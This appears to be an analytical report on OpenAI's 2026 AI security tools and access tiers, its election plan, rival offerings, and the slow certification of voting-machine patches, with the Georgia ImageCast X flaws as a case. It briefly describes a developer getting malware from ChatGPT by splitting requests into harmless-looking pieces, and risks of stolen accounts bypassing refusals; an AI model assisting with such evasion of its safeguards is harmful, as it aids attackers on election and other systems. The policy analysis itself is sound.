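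The share of flaws found in Semgrep's second test was far below OpenAI's 92 per cent. Semgrep explains that models judge code well once they look at it but are bad at deciding where to look, and can miss up to 90 per cent of the places where a web application accepts requests. Codex Security may avoid some of this because it goes through a repository commit by commit. Still, OpenAI chose the code for its own benchmark, and a voting-machine maker should probably not expect the agent to find nine in ten of the flaws in its code. Semgrep's 2025 test also found that repeated runs on the same code gave different results, so a single scan that finds no flaws is weak evidence that there are none.

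The Berkeley experiment gives some reason to think that the sandbox step in Codex Security would have removed most of the false alarms. The team built a tool, Revelio, in which an inexpensive model lists suspicious code and a stronger one tries to write an input that triggers each flaw. Revelio reports a flaw only if a separate program, which watches for memory errors, detects one when the input runs. It found 175 real vulnerabilities in the same projects with no false alarms. The improvement came from software that forced the model to prove each claim. When the researchers kept the model the same in a smaller trial and only told it in the prompt to follow this procedure, between 22 and 31 per cent of its reports were still false.

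Codex Security also tests suspected flaws, but OpenAI does not promise that every finding will pass such a test before an engineer sees it. Memory errors are also unusually easy to confirm by machine. If a registration website lets a clerk in one county edit another county's records, the program may not crash or show any other sign a monitor could detect, so someone has to know that the rules forbid it. Semgrep's second test is another reason for caution. Semgrep found that Claude Security, Anthropic's equivalent product, did no better than the same Claude model with a good prompt, at nearly a hundred times the cost per real flaw. Semgrep has an interest in that result, although it also receives grants from OpenAI.

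People who used OpenAI's models for real security work reported a similar mix of strengths and problems. In June 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits, an OpenAI partner, spent a week looking for bugs in 19 open-source projects with Codex and GPT-5.5-Cyber. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs and 64 proposed code changes, 37 of which the projects had already accepted. GPT-5.5-Cyber set up a fuzzing lab in less than a day, which the firm thought would have taken an expert two or three weeks.

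But the models also produced plausible false alarms, and without guidance they rated everything as critical. That is a reason to treat any count of "critical and high" findings, including OpenAI's 3,000, with some care. Trail of Bits had the most success with projects that had written down what counted as a vulnerability and how serious each kind was. This supports OpenAI's decision to let customers edit the threat model, and suggests that a manufacturer would get much more out of Codex Security if its own engineers spent time on those edits.

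Trail of Bits concluded that finding bugs had become the easy part, and that most of the work now lay in confirming them, judging their severity and writing patches that maintainers would accept. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, fixed eight reported flaws within hours, a speed that makers of certified voting systems can rarely match.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* announced TAC and $10 million in credits for defensive security work. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it considered its most capable model for cybersecurity so far. It gave the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a company that wants to patch its product or from someone who plans to break into it.

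OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests for help stealing passwords. It also runs classifiers, separate programs that scan for signs of hacking and can stop a conversation. Both sometimes hinder defenders, whose work can closely resemble an attacker's. OpenAI therefore introduced identity checks. Approved users would face fewer refusals and interruptions, but they still had to follow the company's usage policies. Individuals could prove their identity with a photograph of a government ID, which a company called Persona checked. Researchers who wanted more permissive models could ask to join a separate, invitation-only programme.

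On 14 April OpenAI said it was expanding TAC to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added higher tiers and a new model for them, GPT-5.4-Cyber. This was GPT-5.4 with further training to make it "cyber-permissive", so that it refused fewer security requests. It could also help with binary reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without seeing its source code. This could help people who have to check voting software whose code the manufacturer keeps secret. The developer Simon Willison (2026) found OpenAI's account of the programme "difficult to follow".

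By this time OpenAI was more worried about what its models could do than in its 2024 and 2025 threat reports. In the April post it rated GPT-5.4 "high" for cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks. It therefore at first limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers.

US government agencies could not use the new model at launch, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program*, though OpenAI said it was discussing access with them. OpenAI did let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute test the model. It announced this on 16 April in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), where it also named 17 companies and organizations that had signed up to support its cyber-defence work. Eight were financial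 firms, such as JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, the rest were technology and security companies, and none made voting equipment.

### The three access levels of May 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, and on 7 May it described three levels of access in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

| Level | Who could use it | Security work it was meant for |
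|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Ordinary users | General work, with standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with TAC | Verified defenders | Reviewing code, analysing malware, ranking vulnerabilities, testing patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A limited group of defenders responsible for critical infrastructure | Authorized attacks on a system to test its defences |

OpenAI illustrated the differences with two requests about a publicly known flaw. The first was for a working demonstration of the flaw, which a defender might use to check that a patch works. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a program to detect vulnerable versions of the software. With TAC, it wrote the demonstration and a deliberately vulnerable program to test it on.

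The second request was to run the attack against a live server. This time GPT-5.5 with TAC declined and suggested ways to check the server without attacking it. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote software to carry out the attack and showed that it worked on a test system. The request, as OpenAI printed it, included no evidence that the user owned the server or had permission to attack it. Preventing misuse of GPT-5.5-Cyber therefore depends largely on how well OpenAI chooses its users.

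OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to accept more security requests, not to be much better at security work than GPT-5.5, and warned that it might not beat the standard model on every test. It recommended the middle level, GPT-5.5 with TAC, for most defenders. That level would probably have been enough for a manufacturer reviewing its own code, which would have needed GPT-5.5-Cyber only for something like a realistic attack on its own equipment. Election defenders could in principle qualify for the top level, because election systems count as critical infrastructure.

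OpenAI said that even under TAC it would continue to block password theft, malware use, and attacks on other people's systems. It would also block help with hiding from security software or keeping secret access to a hacked computer.

From 1 June, individuals with access to the most capable and permissive models also had to turn on Advanced Account Security, which requires a phishing-resistant login. Such logins typically use a physical key or a passkey stored on a device, neither of which works on a fake website. Organizations could instead confirm that their own login systems offered similar protection.

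In April, OpenAI also warned that it might limit access to its permissive models when it could not see how they were being used, because it relies partly on monitoring to catch misuse. This could affect business customers with Zero Data Retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI does not keep their prompts or the answers. It could also affect customers who reach the models through another company's platform, since OpenAI may not know who the end user is or what they are trying to do.

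Some election vendors already worry about sharing details of their vulnerabilities with CISA, and a conversation with GPT-5.5-Cyber about an unpatched tabulator would contain such details. The voting-machine maker might prefer that OpenAI keep no record of the conversation, but OpenAI would want one in case the user turned out to be an attacker.

### Is identity a good test?

The main reason to check users' identities is that OpenAI can learn little about a user's intent from a single request. Stricter refusals might have stopped the Russian-speaking developer who asked ChatGPT for malware in harmless-looking pieces, but they would also have blocked programmers who wanted the same code for ordinary reasons. OpenAI has better grounds for answering if it knows that the user works for an election software company than if it has only the prompt to go on.

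OpenAI also thinks identity checks are fairer than choosing customers by hand. It said in April that it did not want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and that it hoped to automate approval using clear, objective criteria. A small company with no contacts at OpenAI would then have about the same chance of approval as a large bank.

However, a passport photo cannot show what someone intends to do. A qualified security tester could pass every check and then attack a system without permission, or sell a vulnerability to a foreign government. OpenAI can investigate and ban that person afterwards, and this threat deters people who have given their real names more than it deters anonymous hackers. But a ban may come too late if the person needed only one working exploit.

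Criminals can also steal an approved user's account, though the login rules make this harder. Malware such as ScopeCreep's can steal login cookies, the small files that keep a browser signed in, and someone with a stolen cookie can sometimes use an account without logging in. A TAC account is also a more attractive target than an ordinary one because the thief would get a model that refuses less.

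The top level fits poorly with OpenAI's argument about fairness. In May, GPT-5.5-Cyber still required a separate application and stronger checks, and OpenAI chose who took part, which is the kind of central decision it said it wanted to avoid. These restrictions are a sensible precaution for a model that will attack live servers on request, but they favour organizations with the staff to apply for such a tool and supervise it, and few county election offices have that staff.

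OpenAI accepted part of this criticism. It wrote on 7 May that before it could widen access responsibly, it needed more confidence in what system users were targeting and whether they had permission, as well as in who they were. In the meantime, TAC probably makes misuse less likely without preventing it. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for most defensive work, since the middle level mainly removes obstacles to tasks that determined attackers can already do with other models. It is harder to justify for GPT-5.5-Cyber, where one bad approval could do more harm.

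### Anthropic's narrower release

Anthropic was more cautious. In April 2026 it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding vulnerabilities. Instead, it gave about 40 organizations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix the worst flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. GPT-5.4-Cyber came out a week later, and Willison called it OpenAI's answer to Mythos.

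Anthropic held back a model because of its skill, while OpenAI let everyone use GPT-5.5, its most capable model at the time, and restricted versions of it that refused less. OpenAI's approach therefore depends more on GPT-5.5's refusals, because anyone who gets around them has roughly the same technical ability available as an approved user of GPT-5.5-Cyber. Anthropic's approach avoids this problem as long as the company can keep the model to itself, but it leaves out nearly all defenders, including most who protect election systems.

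How much defenders lose by waiting depends on how far ahead the restricted model is. Hou and colleagues credited Project Glasswing with extraordinary progress in finding flaws, but they also found 19 previously unknown vulnerabilities in seven well-tested open-source projects using two of Anthropic's cheaper, much weaker public models, for about $300 in total. Defenders could therefore make a good start without Mythos, but so could attackers, which weakens the case for making defenders wait. The head start is most valuable for flaws that only the strongest model can find, and for software that millions of people depend on and that its makers can patch quickly.

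Voting machines are a difficult case for either policy. Their manufacturers may need months to test and approve a patch, so they would benefit from early access to the best tools. But there are only about ten registered manufacturers, and a programme limited to the most widely used software could easily leave them out. OpenAI's broader approach allowed it to include them.

### The April action plan and Daybreak

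OpenAI argued for wider access at the end of April in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan for government and industry. The plan rejects limiting powerful models to "a very small number of approved partners", though it does not name Anthropic. OpenAI said that attackers would not wait, that existing models were already useful to them, and that more capable ones would soon spread beyond a few American companies. It believed the safest course was to equip trustworthy defenders faster than attackers could adapt.

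This argument is strongest for organizations that can act on what they find. Faster discovery helps a company that patches its website the same day, but one that takes a year may only end up with a longer list of known problems. The plan includes old equipment and slow patching as part of the problem, but most of its proposals concern information sharing and access to AI.

The plan has five parts. OpenAI would widen access for defenders, coordinate with governments and other companies, protect its models from theft, monitor how people use them, and help ordinary users stay safe online. As part of the monitoring, it said it would compare suspicious activity with outside intelligence to find hackers and stolen accounts. If it found abuse, it could ask users to log in again, or reduce or remove their access. These measures partly answer the objections to TAC, provided OpenAI notices the abuse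 in time.

In the plan, OpenAI promised to open TAC to government defenders "at every level", including state and local governments, starting within days. The plan's examples ranged from public health systems to benefit payments but did not include elections. Finance was the first industry on its priority list.

OpenAI also recognized that many small public bodies could not run advanced security models themselves, so it planned to reach them through security companies, sector-specific organizations, and programmes supported by CISA. This route was less reliable for election offices than it would have been two years earlier, because the EI-ISAC, the obvious intermediary, had lost its federal funding.

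The plan called for governments and companies to share information about hackers more quickly, including their methods, targets and ways of avoiding safeguards. It suggested a government-run hub where AI companies could exchange warnings in real time. Such information could have helped election defenders, particularly after they lost much of their federal threat intelligence. But OpenAI proposed working through existing government channels and groups of AI companies, and made no specific commitment to warn state or local election officials.

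On 11 May OpenAI launched Daybreak, which brought its cyber-defence tools and access programmes together under one name. Sixteen days later, in the May plan, OpenAI offered Codex Security and TAC to registered manufacturers of voting systems. Patch the Planet became part of Daybreak in June, and OpenAI later introduced new kinds of access called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

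## The election plan of 27 May 2026

In the May plan, OpenAI offered security tools to voting machine makers but promised state election officials only briefings. The plan, published as *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), had five aims: to give people reliable information about voting and results, support the people who defend election systems, make AI-generated content easier to identify, stop misuse, and keep ChatGPT politically neutral. It covered support for defenders in two paragraphs.

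On 20 October OpenAI added an update to the top of the same web page, saying that access was free and naming more kinds of recipients. Visitors now read the October terms first and could easily mistake them for the May offer.

### The wording of the offer

OpenAI began by saying that it believed AI had "a critical role in hardening digital infrastructure" and that it was committed to resilience "in ways that support election execution". It made no specific commitments in either statement. It then described Daybreak, Codex Security and TAC in much the same terms as in its earlier announcements.

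Only one sentence dealt with what OpenAI was doing for election defenders. In it, OpenAI first said that it had already offered "Codex Security as well as TAC access" to registered manufacturers of voting systems in the United States. It didn't say when it had made the offer or whether anyone had accepted.

The word "registered" limited the offer to the roughly ten companies on the EAC's main list. It makes sense to start with them because Codex Security works on source code, which manufacturers have for their machines but a county that buys a tabulator normally does not. One manufacturer's fix could also make elections safer in hundreds of counties. And OpenAI could verify ten companies much more easily than several thousand election offices.

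OpenAI said it was "engaging" NASS and NASED to make sure state election authorities received briefings on "the latest cyber capabilities and our tools for defenders". It gave no dates, and did not say whether its own staff would give the briefings or how many states had agreed to take part.

It is hard to tell how much the manufacturers gained from the offer. Codex Security had been open to paying business customers since March, and any company could apply for TAC. OpenAI may have promised the manufacturers faster approval, lower prices or help setting up the tools, but it mentioned none of these in May. A direct invitation still has some value, since a small voting-machine company might not have heard of either tool or thought it would qualify.

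### What OpenAI left open

The plan's most obvious omission was whether manufacturers would pay the normal rate, a reduced rate or nothing. Scanning a large codebase with a frontier model can be expensive, and the smaller registered manufacturers sell to a small market.

OpenAI also did not specify the level of access. "TAC access" could have meant GPT-5.5 with TAC or the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber. A manufacturer would have needed GPT-5.5-Cyber only if it wanted to stage a realistic attack on its own machines.

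OpenAI also offered little help with fixing the flaws the tools found. It did not offer engineers to check the patches that Codex Security proposes, or money for testing. If checking and fixing take most of the effort, as Trail of Bits found, a company with few programmers might find flaws faster than it could check and fix them.

A bigger problem may be that the offer left out companies that supply only registration databases or poll books. OpenAI did not mention them, and they are not on the EAC's main list. The offer therefore omitted equipment that outsiders can probe remotely, while covering the equipment that is hardest to attack that way.

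One defence of this choice is that tabulators count the votes, so a flaw in one could do more harm to a result, or to public trust in it, than a flaw in a website. But most voters now use paper ballots, which let officials catch a wrong count. If poll books fail on election morning, voters may wait for hours or give up, and a recount cannot add the votes of those who left. The two groups of companies are linked in at least one case, since Liberty Vote's owner also founded KNOWiNK, the leading maker of poll books. OpenAI did not say whether a registered manufacturer could use the tools on a sister company's products.

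The offer did not include county and municipal offices either, although they run their own websites, email and office computers. In its April action plan, OpenAI had promised to open TAC to state and local governments. That month it was also working to get state governments access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to an Axios report summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities*. An election office might therefore have qualified as part of its state or county government, but OpenAI did not mention this in the May plan, where election officials were most likely to look for it.

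State bans on private election funding may have made direct help harder, because some of them also cover free security services. A manufacturer can accept free software without breaking such a law. OpenAI did not say whether this influenced its choice, but a company that wanted to avoid a political fight had reason to be careful. Bernard (2026) points out in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that even Mark Zuckerberg's politically neutral donation to election offices in 2020 led Trump to threaten him with prison.

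OpenAI presented the plan as its approach to elections around the world, but its security offer covered only the United States. OpenAI planned to show live vote counts in ChatGPT for Brazil's October 2026 election. Brazil's electoral authority writes the software for the country's voting machines, so it could have used a tool like Codex Security, but OpenAI did not offer it one in the plan.

### Tools for manufacturers, briefings for officials

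Some early press reports made the offer sound broader than it was. The first, Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections*, initially said that OpenAI was offering its cybersecurity products to "state officials", but later correctly named the manufacturers as the recipients. CyberScoop's *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms* reported that OpenAI had made both tools available to "election officials". Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms* got the distinction right.

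Axios and CyberScoop also wrote that OpenAI was briefing the two associations. OpenAI had instead said it was working with the associations so that state authorities would be briefed. Some briefings may have already begun, but the plan does not show this.

An official with Codex Security could have scanned the code of a state-built registration website, while one who had only attended a briefing would know that such scans were possible but would still have to find someone to do them.

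A briefing on "the latest cyber capabilities" would presumably have explained what new AI models could do, including how quickly they could find a vulnerability and write an exploit for it. OpenAI had given federal officials a similar briefing on 21 April, where it demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber. State officials could have used such information to decide how urgently to install patches, or what to ask their vendors. The other half of the briefing, on OpenAI's own tools, would have been partly a sales presentation, but useful to offices that did not know what was available.

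But state officials were most worried about losing classified briefings on which foreign groups were planning to attack elections, and how. CISA and other agencies used to give these briefings regularly, NASS wrote in a letter of 11 March 2026. By then the government had paused new applications for security clearances, so newly elected officials could not have attended even if the briefings had continued.

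Officials raised the problem again in July at a NASS conference in South Dakota, according to Votebeat's *As Trump talked elections, secretaries of state compared notes at a conference*. No one came from CISA, the FBI or the EAC, and NASS's executive director said she had not invited federal speakers because the summer meeting usually deals with state matters. Several secretaries of state said they had not received the Department of Homeland Security's usual briefings that year. Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, said that states could buy security assessments but not "a U.S. government-grade intelligence assessment". Connecticut's secretary of state, Stephanie Thomas, said the loss affected states unevenly because some had their own agencies that could help.

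OpenAI had some intelligence from its threat investigations, but in the May plan it discussed them under combating misuse and did not connect them with its help for defenders. It said that its teams looked for covert influence operations and other election-related abuse, that it could restrict or close the accounts involved, and that it would keep publishing threat reports. It did not mention hackers who might target election systems, or describe any channel for passing threat information to election offices, whether through NASS, NASED, an ISAC or direct contact.

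OpenAI had not promised to warn election officials privately about threats, so they could count only on its public reports. It may still have intended to warn them privately about a serious threat, as it had told some people in government about STORM-2035 in 2024.

Ohio's Republican secretary of state, Frank LaRose, told Votebeat that the federal briefings had been of "limited value" and that much of what he heard in classified sessions was already public. If he is right, a good public report could replace a large part of a briefing. However, OpenAI's reports usually come out after it has closed the accounts, and sometimes months after the activity, so they are better for learning how attackers work than for stopping an attack in progress. They also cover only people who used OpenAI's models, while a federal briefing could draw on everything the intelligence agencies knew.

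### The two bills OpenAI endorsed

In the plan, OpenAI supported two bills led by Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, with Republican co-sponsors. The one closer to election security is S. 2346, the *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act*, which Klobuchar introduced in July 2025 with Susan Collins and Mark Kelly. It would give the EAC 60 days after enactment to publish voluntary guidelines for election offices, in consultation with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards.

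The guidelines would have to cover four subjects:

- the risks and benefits of using AI to run elections
- the cybersecurity risks that AI creates for election offices
- how AI-generated information affects officials' efforts to give voters accurate information, and how they should respond
- how AI-generated information can spread false claims that weaken trust in elections

The EAC would also have to study how election offices and others used AI in the 2024 elections, and then update the guidelines. OpenAI called the guidelines "especially important given increased cyber capabilities of frontier models".

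Good guidelines could have helped a county clerk decide, for example, whether to let staff paste voter records into a chatbot. But the bill provided no money, and offices would have been free to ignore the guidelines. The 60-day deadline also left little time to consult the people who would use them.

Klobuchar's earlier version of the bill got through the Senate Rules Committee in May 2024 and reached the Senate's calendar but never passed, according to The Lobby News' *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act*. In late June 2026, the new bill was still before the same committee, with no votes, according to PolicySoup's *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act*. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

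Even if Congress had passed the bill, the EAC probably could not have carried it out. The agency normally has four commissioners and needs the approval of three to act. One resigned on 30 April, so it had only the required three when OpenAI endorsed the bill. On 9 July the White House dismissed two of them by email and allowed the third to resign, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commission Without Commissioners* (2026). If the bill had become law on the day of the endorsement, the guidelines would have been due on 26 July, about two weeks after the last commissioners left. The bill's deadline for the study of the 2024 elections, 31 July 2026, has also passed.

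The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (2026) explained in an August notice that EAC staff can still draft reports for future commissioners to consider but cannot adopt final ones. Staff can still test and certify voting systems under powers that the commissioners delegated earlier. The dismissals therefore hurt the bill more than they hurt OpenAI's offer, since manufacturers could still submit patched systems for approval. In October, Stella (2026) reported in *Despite Trump's efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency* that the EAC had kept up much of its core work.

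The other bill, S. 1213, would prohibit people and political committees from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated audio, images or video of federal candidates to influence an election or raise money, with some exceptions, according to The Lobby News' *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act*. Klobuchar introduced it in March 2025, with co-sponsors including Collins and fellow Republican Josh Hawley. LegiScan's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* showed no action after the bill was referred to the Rules Committee the day it was introduced.

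OpenAI gave up little by endorsing the bills. Bernard notes that neither appears to place any burden on the AI companies whose models produce deceptive media. S. 1213 would regulate those who distribute it, and S. 2346 would assign work to a federal agency. OpenAI's support is therefore weak evidence that it would accept rules on its own conduct, though that does not make either bill a bad idea.

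### Pressure from Congress and the reception

Before OpenAI published the plan, members of Congress had mostly pressed AI companies about false information. On 16 March, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to OpenAI and 16 other companies about deepfakes, which are realistic but fake images, audio or video. In the letter, which his office published in *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026), he asked AI companies to mark content made with their products, share ways of detecting it, help journalists check suspicious media quickly, and give victims of impersonation a way to report it.

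Warner wrote that an "abrupt pullback in federal resources" had made cooperation between companies, states and civil society more important. He was writing about manipulated media, though, and did not ask for measures to protect voting machines or registration databases. Two months later, House members asked AI companies about the sources of their training data and the accuracy of the answers voters received (Rep. Lawler's office, *Joint Letter to AI Companies on Election*, 2026).

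The May plan met some of Warner's requests. OpenAI was adding an invisible watermark to its images and previewing a public website where people could check whether an image came from its tools. The plan did not describe a fast channel for journalists or a way for victims to report impersonation. It also offered security tools to manufacturers, which Warner had not requested.

The plan was generally well received, but most of the praise was for parts other than the security offer. David Becker, who runs the nonprofit Center for Election Innovation & Research, told CyberScoop that it was "always a good thing" when technology companies accepted their duty to give users accurate information, and that OpenAI seemed to be doing so. He hoped others would follow. Becker did not discuss the security offer in the remarks CyberScoop published.

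CyberScoop also observed that the plan combined pieces of earlier announcements, such as a watermarking partnership from the week before. It identified the arrangement with the Associated Press for live vote counts as new. The section on defenders included Codex Security, TAC and Daybreak, which already existed, but OpenAI had not previously announced that it was offering them to voting-machine makers. Neither CyberScoop nor Campaigns & Elections quoted a manufacturer or a state official about the offer, so readers in May had only OpenAI's statement that it had been made.

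### How Anthropic and Google compared

OpenAI was the first of the three companies to include AI security tools in a plan for the midterms. Anthropic's plan, published a month earlier, did not include them, and Google published its plan in September.

| Plan | AI security tools offered | Who could get them | Stated price | Threat findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 24 April | None | – | – | No sharing mentioned |
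| OpenAI, 27 May | Codex Security and TAC | Registered manufacturers | None given | Public reports |
| Google, 9 September | Fairwind | Election and government officials, campaigns, journalists | Free | Public reports, also shared with officials and companies |

Anthropic focused on political bias, misuse and voter information. Its rules forbid using Claude to interfere with voting systems, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), but the company offered election defenders no security help. Some partners with access to Claude Mythos Preview were in the US government, but Bernard found in June that Anthropic had announced nothing specifically for elections.

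Anthropic published more evidence about misuse than OpenAI. It tested two models on 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests related to elections, and they responded appropriately 100 and 99.8 per cent of the time. They scored 94 and 90 per cent in simulated conversations with people running influence operations. OpenAI said in the May plan that its detection had improved since 2024, but gave no figures.

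Google's offer was broader than OpenAI's. In June, Bernard found that Google's cyber-defence programmes for elections had no clear focus on AI. That changed on 9 September, when *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) listed the Fairwind Program among the free tools for election officials. Fairwind gives them access to an advanced Google model that can find and fix software vulnerabilities by itself. Google also offered stronger protection for officials' accounts and Project Shield, which keeps election websites online when attackers flood them with traffic.

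For a small county office, these last two were probably more useful than any vulnerability-finding model, because they deal with common attacks and need no source code and little technical skill. Fairwind has much the same limitation that Codex Security would have had for local officials, who cannot repair a vendor's software without its code. It is also unclear how prominently Google promoted Fairwind. Google's standing page on elections, *We're committed to supporting democratic processes around the world*, does not include it in the list of free security tools.

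Google also went further on threat information, saying it shared its findings with government officials as well as publishing them. It did not say whether those officials included state or local election officials, so an election office could not have relied on a warning from Google either.

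## Finding and fixing flaws in voting software before November 2026

A voting-machine maker that accepted OpenAI's offer on 1 June 2026 had 155 days until the midterms. That was probably enough time to find and confirm flaws in its software, and perhaps to get approval for a small patch. A larger change would almost certainly have come too late for the election. In August 2026, voting machines in Georgia were still running software with flaws that researchers had reported to the state five years earlier.

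### From discovery to the polling place

Suppose Codex Security found a flaw in the code that loads election files on a ballot-marking device. The maker's engineers would reproduce the flaw on a real machine, write a patch and check that it broke nothing else, which might take days or weeks. Unlike most software companies, a maker of certified voting systems would then need federal approval before sending the patch to its customers. Under the EAC's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual*, a maker that puts an unapproved change into use can lose the system's certification and have its own registration suspended.

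The rules depend on the size of the change. A "minor change" updates one discrete part of the system, doesn't change the vote-counting logic, and takes a laboratory less than about 100 hours to review. The maker sends the change to a federally accredited private laboratory, which either endorses it as minor or reclassifies it as a "modification". The EAC makes the final decision. For a modification, the laboratory writes a test plan, tests the changed parts and anything they affect, and checks that the whole system still works together.

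A patch for a single flaw could count as a minor change, since the manual mentions using the minor-change process for "software updates and patches". The EAC's *VVSG Lifecycle Policy* (2023) also allows security fixes to systems certified under older standards, and gives staff five business days to decide whether a proposed change qualifies.

The EAC approves some minor changes quickly. Hart InterCivic submitted one on 7 July 2026 and the EAC approved it eight days later, according to the notice *HRT-01764* (spumphrey, 2026). But that change dealt with a discontinued item, and other minor changes that the EAC approved in June replaced a power cord and a memory device, so these changes are a poor guide to how quickly a laboratory would pass new security code.

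Modifications take much longer. Dominion applied for testing of version 5.17 of its voting system on 4 October 2022 and received certification 163 days later, on 16 March 2023, according to the EAC's *D-Suite* page. At that speed, a maker that applied on 1 June 2026 would receive certification on 11 November, eight days after the election. Dominion's version 5.20 took more than 15 months, and Hart's Verity Vanguard 1.1 took nearly 11. All three were general releases, so a modification limited to one security problem might be certified faster.

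Most states then do their own review, and one manufacturer told the EAC that "no state does it the same way". The EAC's *The Road to Widespread Deployment of Next Generation VVSG 2.0-Certified Voting Systems* (2026) says state certification may take weeks or months, with further review for updates. The Wisconsin Elections Commission has a change-order application for trivial changes but requires a full review of material ones. New Mexico certified a variant of version 5.17 about three and a half months after the federal approval, according to a Dominion Voting Systems letter to the state (2025). In Florida, an application Liberty Vote submitted in November 2025 was still in progress 15 weeks later, according to the Florida Department of State's *Certification/Approval Status and Test Schedule* (2026).

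Finally, someone has to install the new version on every machine and test it, and poll workers may need training. The times below for finding a flaw and for installation are rough estimates, and the others come from the cases above.

| Step | Who does it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the flaw and write a patch | Manufacturer | Days to weeks |
| Federal approval of a minor change | Laboratory and EAC | Weeks, sometimes less |
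| Federal approval of a modification | Laboratory and EAC | 5 to 15 months |
| State approval | State election office | Weeks to months |
| Installation | State, counties and technicians | Weeks to years |

In an emergency, the EAC can waive testing of a change to a voting system until after an election, if the system's maker and the state's chief election official ask at least five days beforehand. They must show that the system cannot be used in the election without the change. A machine with a security flaw usually still works, so most security patches would probably not qualify.

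On an optimistic schedule, a voting-machine maker could have found a flaw in June, won federal approval for a minor change in August and had the patch ready for a few fast-moving states in September. By then, many counties would have been preparing ballots and reluctant to update their machines. A maker could more easily have sent customers a workaround, such as stricter rules about who handles memory sticks.

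Manufacturers could have gained more from scanning products not yet on sale. By May 2026, five manufacturers had systems in testing under the newest federal standards or had applied for testing. The EAC treats changes to a system under test as part of the same round of testing, so a manufacturer can fix a flaw during testing without a separate change order. Voters would benefit from those fixes only after 2026.

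### The ImageCast X in Georgia

The ImageCast X is a touchscreen tablet that voters use to mark and print their ballots. Dominion, now Liberty Vote, made it, and Georgia has used it for all in-person voters since 2020. In September 2020, as part of a lawsuit over the state's voting equipment, a court let J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan and Drew Springall of Auburn University test one. In about 12 person-weeks of testing, they found flaws in nearly every part an attacker could reach (Halderman 2023).

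The worst flaw was in how the device loaded election files, which come from the county's central computer in a compressed archive. An attacker who controlled that computer could alter the archive so that unpacking it overwrote files outside the intended folder. The attacker could then run any code on every ImageCast X in the county. The researchers also forged technicians' smart cards and showed how a voter could attack the device by plugging a small gadget into the printer cable. They knew of no evidence that anyone had used the flaws to change votes.

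| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | Georgia's lawyers receive the researchers' report, which the court keeps sealed |
| December 2021 | The court orders the parties to share it with Dominion |
| June 2022 | CISA confirms nine flaws in a public advisory |
| October 2022 | Dominion submits version 5.17 for federal testing |
| March 2023 | The EAC certifies version 5.17 |
| June 2023 | The court releases the report, with a few passages removed |
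| August 2026 | Georgia has still not installed the update statewide |

The court's secrecy delayed the repair because Dominion could not start fixing flaws it had not seen. Version 5.17 was also a much larger update than a patch. Dominion Voting Systems' *Democracy Suite System Change Notes* list a newer version of Windows, extra encryption of election databases and a new way for the ImageCast X to check smart cards. Halderman and Springall had no access to version 5.17, so they could not confirm that it fixed the flaws.

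In 2023 Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, called the existing system "battle tested". His office planned to try the update in five counties that autumn and install it statewide only after the 2024 presidential election, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. The office wanted to test the update thoroughly before changing tens of thousands of touchscreens and scanners. There was some reason for caution, because according to Halderman a botched earlier update had let anyone with a keyboard exit the voting application and install software.

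Dominion hired the research organization MITRE to review the findings. MITRE (2022) judged the attacks "operationally infeasible", assuming that officials strictly controlled access to the equipment. Halderman replied that officials had not done so. In early 2021, insiders in at least one Georgia county gave outsiders access to its election equipment, and copies of the software spread widely. MITRE also had no machine to test. More than 25 security experts asked MITRE to withdraw the report.

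Halderman also objected to the state's timetable because, by announcing the delay, Georgia had told attackers that they had nearly 18 months to prepare. The state planned "health checks" to confirm that each machine ran the approved software, but that software was the version with the flaws, and malware could fake the result.

The researchers had the better argument about whether Georgia needed the update, especially after CISA confirmed the flaws and urged officials to reduce the risk as soon as possible. Georgia had a fair case for not rushing a new version into a presidential election, but that case weakened after the election, when money became the main obstacle. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia passed on election upgrades. A Princeton researcher exploited weaknesses in system* (2026) reports that the secretary of state's office proposed a $15 million software patch in 2025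 but got no funding. In 2026 the office did not request funding, and the legislature again provided none.

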